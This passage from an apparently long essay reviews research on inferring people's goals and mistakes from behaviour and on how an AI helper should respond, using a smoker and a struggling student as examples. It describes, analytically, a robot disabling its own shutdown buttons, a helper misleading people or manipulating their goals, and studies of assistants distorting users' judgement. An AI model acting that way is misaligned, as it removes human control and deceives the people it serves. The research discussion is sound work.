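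Applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit, because they add almost nothing to the behaviour. The first, for example, combines a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the goal with a reward function that is always zero. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only two minus signs, so the reversed version of a sensible explanation is about as simple as the original.

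These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation of a person is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann prove them for languages in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, need only short programs. In an appendix, they sketch a proof for complexity measures that count a program's running time as well as its length. Restricting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, because each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function.

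They conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason is that a full account of someone's planner would have to give the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, how much participants would pay for goods changed with irrelevant digits from their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, so a reasonable explanation must include choices that behaviour does not settle. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, without success.

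The case against relying on simplicity holds even if the conjecture is false, because the reasonable explanation is then about as simple as the degenerate ones. Small differences in complexity can still produce large differences in probability. The usual method halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program length, so one that is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. But a ten-bit difference can easily depend on the choice of programming language, in which case the observer's choice of language determines what they conclude the person wants.

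We may still be able to learn what people want, but we need some assumption beyond their behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, and infer that people must share many such assumptions. Given a few of them, enough data might settle the rest. Much of the research on inferring goals from imperfect behaviour tests one assumption or another.

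### Building a bias into the inference

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) assumed in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that people may hold false beliefs and give extra weight to the present. They mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that treats all mistakes as random noise could predict the smoking very well and still infer that the person wants to smoke.

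Their own program modelled many possible people, who differed in their tastes, their beliefs about which restaurants were open, how much random error they made, how present-biased they were and whether they foresaw that bias. It then calculated how probable each one was, given the observed moves.

The moves took place in a small town with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. In one scene, a character takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a donut shop on the way. In another, the character takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and reaches the café. Evans and colleagues then gave the program three walks, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café. When the program allowed for present bias, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the character preferring the café. Without that allowance, it inferred a preference for donuts and treated the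 café visit as noise.

Fifty people saw the same three walks, and 54% of them thought that the character preferred the café. This is too close to an even split to show that people generally favour this reading, but it suggests that they weren't just counting visits. People's inferences also depended on what they knew about the character. When 120 people learned that the character had accurate information and had previously preferred the café, they rated explanations based on temptation highest. In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without being given this background. They mentioned false beliefs, or a liking for one shop over another, more often than temptation.

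Which explanation is correct affects how a helper could preserve the character's options. If the character took the longer route to avoid temptation, that route may be the only one by which they can use the café, and a helper that closed it as a pointless detour would in effect take the café away. If the character was heading to the noodle shop because they wrongly believed it was open, an accurate sign would help more. We can't tell from the study which explanation is correct, because the characters are fictional and Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard. They list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

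### Learning the planner from known goals

A researcher can try to learn from data how people plan, instead of choosing a bias in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small mazes. Some chose perfectly, while others were present-biased, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each of these also had a noisy version. The researchers then used a neural network to infer what these people wanted, based on 8,000 examples of their behaviour.

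The table shows how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would obtain by pursuing the inferred goals. It gives the average over all 12 kinds and the result for present-biased people who don't foresee their bias. The last column shows how often each method correctly predicted the moves of those present-biased people in new mazes.

| What the method relied on | Reward, all kinds | Reward, present-biased | Moves predicted, present-biased |
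|---|---|---|---|
| People choose perfectly | 67.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Known goals in 7,000 of the 8,000 examples | 89.5% | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| People are close to perfect | 86.4% | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| People plan the same way in every maze | 2.6% | 2.6% | 71.1% |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour best but recovered almost none of the reward. For the present-biased people, the method that recovered the most reward was the worst at predicting moves. We might expect something like this from the theorem, since a wrong pair can fit behaviour perfectly. A designer therefore cannot validate a human model just by checking its predictions, because a model could correctly predict that a person will watch television every evening and still be wrong about whether they could have studied.

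Assuming that people are close to perfect worked well in these mazes, and it rules out the reversed twin. But it biases a helper that protects options towards explanations in which people are doing what they want. The helper will therefore tend to classify the struggling student as a competent viewer and miss the option the student has lost.

A more direct answer is to find out how people act when some of their goals are known. Experimenters can assign people goals and observe how they pursue them, so we aren't limited to watching people pursue goals they already have. Shah and colleagues found that knowing some of the goals helped, but the neural network they used to learn people's biases planned poorly. For simulated people who chose perfectly, an exact planner that correctly assumed this recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network with known goals. They concluded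 that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) later avoided much of that loss in *Supervised Reward Inference* by training a network to infer goals directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. On the benchmark from Shah and colleagues, the network recovered nearly all the reward for every kind of simulated person. In a separate test, a simulated robot arm gestured towards where an object should go but never picked it up. A robot trained on the goals inferred from these gestures closed 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true goals. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress.

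Schwarzer and colleagues also found that the network could infer the goals of demonstrators who always reached for the mirror image of their goal, because it could learn to reverse a consistent error. That would not work for someone who watches television every evening whether they want to or not. They behave the same way in both cases, so no method could infer from their behaviour alone which they want.

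The method gives the person's goal, but a helper that measures options needs the planner. The same kind of data could provide this too. If experimenters assign each goal to many people and record how often they reach it, they can directly estimate how attainable that goal is. This seems practical for buttons on a panel, where experimenters could ask people to turn on the lamp and count how many succeed.

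The student's case is harder. If we paid them £20 to study tonight and they did, we would learn only that they can study for £20. They might still not study when their only reason is an exam in June. Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee likewise applies only if people behave the same way during training and use. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) also note in *Human irrationality* that experimenters can't directly check what real participants want, so if they misjudge which biases affect people's behaviour or reports, their data will contain the same error. All the demonstrations in both studies came from simulations, which avoid this problem because the programmer sets the goals.

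### Using the wrong human model

A person's mistakes can make their goals easier to infer if the observer knows what kind of mistakes they are. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random worlds. For seven of them, at some degree of irrationality, an observer with the correct model learned more about the person's goals than it would have from a perfectly rational person.

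Their driving simulation shows how this can happen. The driver had one of four possible sets of preferences, so an observer had 2 bits to learn. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever their preferences, and the observer learned less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed, and the observer learned roughly 1 bit.

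Random error can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always picks the better option, whether it is slightly or much better. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person picks it 73% of the time if it is better by 1 and 88% of the time if it is better by 2, so their error rate shows how strongly they prefer it. But the driver who leaves the road is easier to understand, not better at driving, so a helper that learns a lot from people's mistakes still has reason to prevent them.

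The benefit disappears when the observer has the wrong model. Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. But getting the kind of bias right and its strength wrong was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. In one test, an observer with the wrong model of short-sightedness did better than one that allowed only for noise.

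The same seems to hold for measuring options. Suppose a helper designs a panel for someone whose β is 2 but believes it is 3. With ζ = 2, the helper will fit 19 buttons instead of 6. The person then succeeds 29% of the time instead of 60%, and their power is 0.69 bits instead of 1.09. This loss is limited compared with the error from mistaking the struggling student for a competent viewer, which changes the score from 0.01 bits to 1 bit.

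Assuming Boltzmann rationality doesn't solve the student's problem either. A helper that sees the student watch television on nine evenings out of ten will conclude that the student prefers television and sometimes makes a mistake. If it assumes that the student would be just as reliable when they preferred to study, it will estimate a 90% chance of achieving each goal and put the student's power at 0.70 bits.

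*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Skalse and Abate, generalises this point. According to the summary by Schwarzer and colleagues, a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. Given enough data, the Boltzmann assumption leads to the right choices only if people take the best action more often than any other, which the struggling student does not do.

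A small error in our model of how a person acts can lead to a large error in the goals we infer from their behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for tasks with continuous actions, such as pressing a pedal more or less hard. For any human model and any set of observations, there could be a real person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose goals are very far from the ones we would infer. The squared error in the inferred goals is more than half of the largest error possible.

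That person is very contrived. The proof changes their behaviour only at the exact actions that the observer happened to see. Hong and colleagues also prove that, if both the person and the model satisfy a smoothness condition, then

average squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model,

where c is a positive constant that comes from the condition. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the error in the goal. Roughly, the condition rules out people who become less likely to take some action as a goal grows more attractive, and then become more likely to take it again. Many natural biases appear to meet it, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that does not.

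They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity, and often crashed before reaching landing pads that were off to one side. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, and tried to infer the position of the pad using a range of models of the player, from one that played almost perfectly to the imitation. The closer the model was to the real players, the better the inference, and they saw no sudden failures anywhere in that range.

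This is good news for anyone trying to improve a human model, but it applies only partly to a helper that protects options. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the goal if the model were correct, so they set aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Their limit also counts the model's errors only for the person's actual goal, whereas a measure of options needs the model to be accurate for other goals too. A model could be accurate about pilots aiming for a central pad and badly wrong about what would happen if they aimed for one at the side.

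### Changing something to see what happens

A helper can also intervene and see how the person responds. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this with simulated users who repeatedly choose between options and learn how often each one succeeds. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

One kind of biased user misperceives results at a fixed rate. Suppose they mistake half of all failures for successes. An option that works 40% of the time will then seem to work 70% of the time, and one that works 80% will seem to work 90%. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user's choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user whose options actually work 70% and 90% of the time. In their simulations, even the best possible method for telling such users apart was right half the time, no better than guessing. But if a usable option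 has to succeed at least half the time, the biased user has one and the unbiased user has two.

Intervention helped an observer detect confirmation bias, which makes people discount failures of an option they already believe in. Biechy and colleagues made one option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave up on it, while biased users kept choosing it. After 16 forced failures in a row, the observer could nearly always tell the two groups apart. A gentler method, in which the observer interfered only when users chose the option themselves, took 27 rounds but imposed only about 10 failures on an unbiased user.

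Forced failures cannot expose every bias. A user who sometimes overlooks a success but recognises every failure will respond to forced failures exactly as an unbiased user would in some other setting. Intervention doesn't overturn the theorem either, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including when somebody interferes. Biechy and colleagues' method works because they allow only two kinds of user, and they state that their guarantees hold only relative to the models they assume.

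Biechy and colleagues did not test the method on people, and they warn that 16 failures in a row would annoy real users and could make them give up. They also think designers should never fabricate outcomes. The method has another drawback for a helper that wants to preserve options, because disabling a button to see whether someone keeps pressing it takes away an option to find out whether the person had it.

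### Reports, regrets and shared judgements

The easiest way to find out whether someone made a mistake is often to ask them. The student may say the next morning that they regret watching television. But saying so is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it. Whatever the student wants, there is some planner that would make them express regret. Their regret becomes evidence of a mistake once we assume that people are usually sincere and know what they want. That assumption is safe for someone who says they pressed the wrong button, but less safe for the student, who may express regret because studying sounds respectable.

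Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to be cautious about self-reports. People's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. In one study they cite, participants disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A helper that relied on a single answer could therefore end up with a planner that reflects how it asked the question.

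Observing a person's reasoning, if we could, would give us more information than observing their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that his hand is even better. The call fits both goals, but the steps in her reasoning differ. But to use those steps, we would have to know what they represent, such as whether one is a judgement about the cards or about Bob.

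Even when a mistake seems obvious from behaviour, identifying it can depend on an assumption about what the person wanted. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites the economists Kőszegi and Rabin for the view that mistakes are systematic and that behaviour can reveal them. For example, someone who pays £5 for a bet that can return at most £4 has apparently made a mistake. But this follows only if they wanted to make money and not to enjoy the game, an assumption so natural that it is easy to overlook.

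Recent work has begun to automate such judgements. Developers train language models partly on people's comparisons between answers, and the standard method treats all errors in those comparisons as noise with one fixed β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead uses a language model to estimate how likely each comparison is to be biased, and varies β accordingly. This improved the inferred rewards even when the bias estimates were imperfect. A helper could similarly give less weight to choices people made when tired or hurried. The normative assumption would then come from the language model, so any conventional view it had learned about what counts as a mistake would affect which options the helper protected.

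One could also assume that people improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer what someone wants while they are still learning to act well. If people make fewer errors over time, their early failures with a new panel are weak evidence that its buttons are unusable. But Biechy and colleagues show that confirmation bias can stop people from learning. After 1,000 rounds, their simulated biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones, because many had settled permanently on a worse option.

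People can also be taught to fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that teaching people about a particular model of preferences moved their stated preferences towards it. A helper that did this would find the person's planner easier to learn, but it would also change the person whose options it was supposed to preserve. The model's greater accuracy would not show that the change was an improvement.

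Finally, a helper can consider several planners instead of settling on one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to artificial agents. An agent's behaviour only partly reveals how it understands the world, so the paper works out the set of actions the agent might take in a new situation. A helper could likewise calculate a person's power under every planner it considers plausible, and look for actions that do no harm under any of them. The timer is one example, because it could help the struggling student without harming the competent viewer.

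The helper still has to decide which planners are plausible. If it counts all of them as plausible, even the timer fails the test, because under some planner the person would lock the television on exactly the evenings when they want to watch it.

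## Correcting people's mistakes and respecting their choices

A helper with an accurate model of what mistakes a person makes, and when, still has to decide what to do about them. Suppose a smoker who has twice tried to quit asks a household assistant to reorder cigarettes whenever the packet runs low. The assistant could place the order, ask a question first, offer help with quitting, or refuse. Even if it could predict exactly how much the smoker will smoke, it couldn't work out from that alone which of these to do.

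### What a helper gains by changing people

When power is measured by goal attainment, unlike when it is measured by channel capacity, teaching someone to use their panel can increase their power more than any new equipment. With ζ = 2, someone with β = 2 scores at most 1.09 bits, which they reach with six buttons. If lessons raise their β to 3, the same six buttons give 1.94 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to provide useful information, teach skills and moderate conflicts, but this is an intuition they have not derived.

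If β varies with the situation, as in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a helper can also make people more reliable by influencing where they go. Suppose someone is considering a move to a new city. At home they have six places to go in the evening and choose among them with β = 5, which gives them 2.49 bits of power. The new city has a hundred places, but at first they would choose with β = 2, which gives −1.05 bits. A short-sighted helper would discourage the move. If a few months of practice would raise their β to 5 in the new city too, their power there would reach 5.17 bits, so a helper that looks further ahead would support it. But if the helper models β as fixed for each place, it will keep the person at home and never see the evidence that its model is wrong.

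Some options can injure the person who takes them. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to provide the means of self-harm only if it believes that the person will most probably not come to harm, and to be even more reluctant to provide the means of harming others. Their formula shows how cautious it would be. Suppose a person can reliably attain four goals (2 bits), and a power saw would add four more (3 bits). With probability h, however, they will soon have an accident that leaves them able to attain only one (0 bits). On average bits alone, the saw is worth having if h is below 1/3. But the robot's long-term objective gives extra weight to low power. With its three aversion parameters (to inequality between people, inequality over time, and uncertainty) all equal to 1, the robot provides the saw only if

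(1 − h) × 2⁻³ + h × 2⁰ < 2⁻²,

which means that h must be below 1/7, or about 14%. Doubling either of the two inequality parameters lowers the limit to 1/21, or about 5%. A designer who picked these values to treat people fairly would therefore also have decided, perhaps without noticing, how much risk an adult may take with a saw. The formula leaves out what the person wants the saw for and whether they accept the risk.

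A helper may even have a reason to leave people with false beliefs. Imagine ten households that share a water tank. Each takes only its share because it believes the neighbours check the meter, but nobody checks it. If a helper tells them the truth, some will take more, the tank will run dry, and everyone will be able to do less. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might mislead people about one another in situations like this. They suggest adding a penalty for any gap between people's beliefs about each other's behaviour and the predictions of the robot's own model. That would discourage lies about the neighbours, but not lies such as telling the smoker that the shop has run out of cigarettes.

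People may also lose the option to switch off the helper. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its own "pause" and "destroy" buttons. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. It leaves the pause button working unless it predicts that people will use the buttons too often, or estimates that they would lose too much power without its help. People therefore lose control over the robot when it rates its own help most highly, even if that rating is wrong. Heitzig and Potham also warn that a robot's model of the world, especially of human behaviour, could become inaccurate in convenient ways. To discourage dependence, they suggest making the robot assume that it might one day start acting at random or even against people's power. This assumption would presumably also lead the robot to place more value on a working off switch.

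### Overriding people's goals

A helper that tries to satisfy people's goals has reasons to change those goals. In an appendix to their paper on inferring preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that can alter someone's behaviour, whether by manipulative advertising or something more extreme. The machine assigns a very high probability to one account of what the person wants, but a small probability to the possibility that the person always wanted whatever it makes them pursue.

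Suppose that chance is 1%. Left alone, the person achieves 10 by the standard of their present goals. The machine could turn them into an avid collector of bottle tops, who would achieve 9.95 by the old standard and 100 by the new one. The expected value is then

0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.85,

so the machine goes ahead. Because it chooses the new goal, it can look for one that is very easy to satisfy and interferes little with the old ones.

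Armstrong and Mindermann propose a test for such overriding. A machine overrides a person's goals if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, meaning that they do far worse by those goals than they could have. The test can distinguish a manipulative advertisement from an informative one, but it has no natural zero point. People who make mistakes already fall short of the best they could do, so a machine that fails to make them perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. And if the machine knows the goals and can control the behaviour, it can always improve the result by taking control away from a person who errs. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, their formalism leaves out self-determination, so it protects a person's own way of acting only insofar as it serves the person's goals.

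In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that there is one set of goals to override. They study machines whose actions affect what people will later want, and compare eight definitions of serving such people well. Each definition either gives the machine a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be very useful. The choice of standard matters in the smoker's case, because an assistant that turns them into a contented smoker does well if we judge it by what they want a year from now, but badly if we judge it by what they wanted during their last attempt to quit.

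### How to answer the smoker

Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to help people who may be mistaken without taking over. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend one in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), arguing that steering people is often unavoidable. A cafeteria has to display its food in some order, and the order affects what customers take. The manager may as well choose the order that leaves customers better off, as long as they can still take anything they like. The assistant also has to list products in some order, so it could show nicotine patches beside the cigarettes. It could also leave cigarettes off the reorder list until someone adds them.

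This argument is weaker once the smoker has made an explicit request, because the assistant no longer has to pick an arrangement for them. Before placing the first order, it could still ask whether they want to try quitting again. Thaler and Sunstein would want the smoker to be better off by the smoker's own judgement, but the smoker made one judgement when quitting and another when asking for cigarettes. Steering can also restrict people more than it seems to, since many take years to leave a default.

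*Regulation for Conservatives* (2003), by Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, proposes a cost-benefit test. A measure is acceptable if it greatly helps people who are making a mistake and costs everyone else little. If we ignore the cost of running it and its effect on businesses, the test is

p × B > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the proportion of people who are making a mistake, B is what each of them gains, and C is what each of the others loses. Suppose the assistant waits a day before it starts the reorders. If this saves a person acting on a craving 20 units of harm, and costs a person who means it 1 unit of inconvenience, the wait is worthwhile when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. If a refusal has the same benefit but costs the second person 30 units, it is worthwhile only when p is above 60%. The test explains why a short delay needs much less evidence than a refusal does. However, behaviour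 alone can't supply p or B, and small costs add up. An assistant that imposed a day's wait on every doubtful request would soon be a nuisance.

Both proposals require somebody to decide who is making a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to rely on people's choices as far as possible. Roughly, they rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, no matter when they choose or how the options are described. They discard a choice only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood what they were choosing. For example, a smoker who bought "light" cigarettes believing they were harmless has not shown a preference for smoking harmful ones.

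With those purchases removed, the smoker has still chosen to quit on some days and to smoke on others, so neither option ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel had earlier argued, in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), that cues associated with past use can trigger drug use that is a mistake. On that view, we might disregard a purchase prompted by the sight of someone else smoking, but it is harder to disregard a calm request for regular deliveries. The approach lets us avoid claiming to know what the smoker really wants, but it gives the assistant little guidance in the cases where the assistant most needs it.

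In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Robert Sugden argues that people can value opportunity even without coherent preferences, because they want to be able to get whatever they turn out to want at the time. In his view, we don't need to find out what the smoker really wants. A responsible person, in this account, treats their past, present and future choices as their own, even when those choices conflict. *The Community of Advantage* (2018) develops this into a view of economics as advising people on terms that would benefit them all, rather than advising a planner on what is good for them. An assistant that followed Sugden would order the cigarettes, and would just as readily order patches if the smoker asked.

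In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that many behavioural economists treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and then try to work out what the inner agent would choose. A customer might take cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, they might still not prefer the same food in both cases, because the cake's position could still affect how much they feel like eating it.

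This objection is convincing for the smoker, who may know all the relevant facts and still be torn, but much less so for someone who wants the lamp and presses the fan button by mistake. They recognise the mistake as soon as the fan starts, and we don't need a theory of an inner agent to explain it. Sugden's criterion also shares a weakness with channel capacity, because both count an opportunity in full even if the person can't use it. The criterion would fully count the smoker's opportunity to quit, which the smoker has always had but has twice failed to take.

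Amartya Sen's capability approach, set out in *Development as Freedom* (1999) and many earlier works, is about what people are actually able to do and be. Two people who each own a bicycle don't have the same freedom to travel if only one of them can ride. Heitzig and Potham cite this approach as the inspiration for goal-attainment power, which we can use to compare responses to the smoker. Suppose the only possible goals are to smoke and to be a non-smoker, and an attempt to quit would succeed 10% of the time. With cigarettes available, the smoker's power is about 0.01 bits, the same as that of the student who rarely manages to study. If counselling and patches raised the chance of quitting to 60%, the smoker's power would be 0.44 bits. If the assistant instead refused to supply cigarettes, and this made smoking impossible and raised the chance of quitting to 90%, it would be −0.30 bits.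 The best response by this measure is to order the cigarettes and offer serious help with quitting.

However, Sen is concerned with the things people have reason to value, whereas goal-attainment power counts all goals equally. If being a non-smoker counted five times as much as being able to smoke, refusal would score higher than help, with a weighted sum of 4.05 against 2.80. Sen leaves such weights to public discussion, which doesn't settle what the assistant should do for this smoker this morning.

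Most of these approaches would let the assistant ask one question and offer help before the first delivery. They differ more on what it should do if the smoker listens to the offer, waits a day, and repeats the request. Under Camerer and colleagues' test, a refusal would then be hard to justify, because a repeated request is less likely to come from a passing craving and refusing would heavily burden someone who means it.

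### When people restrict one another

Experiments suggest that good intentions are an unreliable guide when people decide which options others should have. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) asked participants, called Choice Architects, to make this decision for another person. Each option was a pair of payments, one on the day of the experiment and the other half a year later. Options that paid more on the first date paid less in total. Each Choice Architect saw three options and had to make at least one available.

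The design rules out several innocent reasons for removing an option. Choice Architects could write any message to the other person, or mark an option with an asterisk to advise against it, so they did not need to remove it to express an opinion. They also could not save anyone from temptation by removing an option, because the other person ranked all three options without knowing which were available and then received the highest-ranked available option.

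Many Choice Architects restricted the options anyway. In one case, the most patient option paid nothing immediately and 15 later. Of the Choice Architects, 15% withheld an option that paid 2 immediately and 9 later, and 31% withheld one that paid 4 immediately and 2 later. A person would prefer either of these to the patient option only if they valued later money less than a third as much as immediate money, which helps explain why these options looked like mistakes. Choice Architects generally believed that their restrictions helped.

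They required slightly more patience when both payments were in the future than when one was immediate. If they had been trying to correct present bias, they should have relaxed the restrictions when both were in the future, since there was no immediate money to tempt anyone. They did take some account of what the other person wanted, and were stricter with people who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than with people who were content to be impatient.

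Ambuehl and colleagues then compared the restrictions with the choices that Choice Architects made for themselves. The more patient Choice Architects were, the more patience they required of others, as if they were applying their own ideals. If they had been trying to protect others from the temptations they gave in to themselves, the most impatient would have been the strictest. Choice Architects also wrongly assumed that others would choose much as they did, so patient and impatient ones expected their restrictions to change the outcome about equally often, although the patient ones were stricter. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were misguided even by the Choice Architects' own aims.

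The payments were small, but the same pattern appeared in participants' views about real policies in a neighbouring country. For example, lighter drinkers gave more support to a higher alcohol tax there. An assistant trained on people's judgements about when to intervene may therefore learn to refuse requests for cigarettes mainly because those people don't smoke.

People seem more willing to leave a choice open when the other person has made a clear factual mistake. In *Free to Fail*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues ran two experiments with members of the American public (about 14,000 people, according to a University of Bergen summary). Each participant, called a spectator, learned about someone who was mistaken about which options they had and was about to choose against their own preferences. Some spectators could take away the person's freedom to choose (a hard intervention), while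 others could give the person information and leave the choice to them (a soft intervention).

Only a minority of spectators made the hard intervention, while a large majority made the soft one. This held whether or not the person was responsible for the mistake. Bartling and colleagues estimate that about half the spectators were welfarists, who judge by how well the person ends up, and about a third were libertarian paternalists, who want to help but only in ways that leave the choice open.

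Information is an unusually good remedy in this experiment because it corrects the only problem. The smoker probably already knows that cigarettes are harmful and that patches exist, so a helper can't assume that Americans would be equally reluctant to restrict an addict. But the results suggest that many people see a downside to removing a choice even when they know the other person is about to make a mistake.

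### Whether power is enough

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* started a long online discussion about whether an AI system that empowers people needs any other aim. The post argues that a safe system need not learn our values in detail, because whatever we want in the long run, we will usually be better placed to get it with more knowledge, health and wealth. It adds that the values that differ most from empowerment are also the most likely to change, so building them into a powerful system could be disastrous if we got them wrong.

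Critics replied that people often protect themselves by giving up options. Parents put a gate at the top of the stairs, and governments restrict some dangerous drugs. Defenders answered that these restrictions empower people over a long enough period, because death, disability and addiction take away far more options than the restrictions do. Someone may gain power by committing in advance to avoid an addictive drug.

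That answer seems right about the effects of addiction, but it raises the question of why anyone would need the gate. A person who never made mistakes could avoid falling down the stairs without one. A critic therefore objected that the system would need a model of human irrationality, which is among the hardest parts of the problem that empowerment was supposed to avoid. The defender thought an accurate model of the world would be enough, because the system could predict that the gate prevents a fall even if a child doesn't understand why it is there.

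The critic has the stronger argument. To predict the fall, the system must know how the child will behave as well as how steep the stairs are. A measure such as channel capacity, which is based only on the best possible use of the child's movements, would be lower with the gate in place. But predicting behaviour carries a danger too. A system that understands the world much better than we do might see every adult as we see the child, and would then have a reason to restrict adults' choices everywhere.

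Other objections involve people who choose to have fewer options without making a mistake, like the family that decides to have a child. The commenter Zhao mentions tourists who go down in a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to trees. In the most serious example, another commenter, JenniferRM, imagines a person who decides to die after centuries of a full life, which a system that maximized this person's empowerment would never agree to.

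The defender welcomed that result and argued that a well-designed system should prevent suicide. Suppose a tumour makes a happy man suicidal. Before the illness, he would have wanted someone to stop him, and he would probably still prefer a cure. This is a strong case for treating the illness and protecting him in the meantime. But it doesn't apply to JenniferRM's example, in which nothing has distorted the person's judgement. The tumour argument depends on what the man wants, whereas empowerment alone would favour stopping both people.

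The measure also depends on how far ahead the system looks. If it looks only a short way ahead, it may prevent people from committing to anything. If it looks very far ahead, it may always favor saving money over spending it on a good meal. The defender accepted this and suggested using learned human preferences for the short term, which is one reason for the "almost" in the title. The smoker's case is mostly about the short term. Cigarettes reduce the smoker's long-run power, but the calculation leaves out the pleasure of smoking one this evening.

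Another problem is that a system could increase someone's power by changing their character. Suppose one system collects resources on Monday and gives them to a person on Tuesday. Another spends Monday brainwashing the person to crave power, and the person collects the resources themselves from Tuesday on. A measure of later power could give both systems the same score. The defender replied that a very capable system would find it easier to produce the wealth directly. But then the person is protected from brainwashing only if it is the less efficient method.

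Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise between empowering people and serving their preferences. The assistant would start by treating all goals alike and gradually give more weight to the ones that a person seems to have. If it also gradually forgot old evidence, it could adapt when the person changed their mind. The assistant could then give some weight to the smoker's enjoyment, but it would again face the difficulty of inferring what the smoker wants from what they do.

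### What AI assistants do to people's judgement

People now bring requests like the smoker's to AI assistants in large numbers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom (Sharma and McCain) work at Anthropic, looked for conversations that might lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really theirs, or to actions that went against their own values.

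The researchers couldn't usually observe what users valued or did afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for such harm. One language model filtered out conversations with little relevance, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The ratings give a rough estimate of how common the problems are, though the rating models were also versions of Claude.

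Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Milder cases were more common, and how often they occurred depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software. At a hundred million conversations a day, even 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

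In many of these conversations, people asked the assistant to take over. Some wanted it to write every message to a romantic partner, including advice on how many hours to wait before sending it, and apparently sent the messages unchanged. Others asked whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel and accepted the verdict. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some of the second group sent messages that the assistant had drafted, regretted it at once, and said that the words weren't really theirs. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret something don't always return to the conversation to say so.

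A measure of options would miss most of this. Someone who sends a scripted message could still have written their own, so no option has disappeared. If the message gets the reply they wanted, their goal-attainment power may even have increased. Sharma and colleagues deliberately define disempowerment by what happens to a person rather than what they are capable of. In their view, losing a skill need not be disempowering, as when people who rely on satellite navigation forget how to steer by the stars. A helper could therefore preserve someone's options while weakening their judgement.

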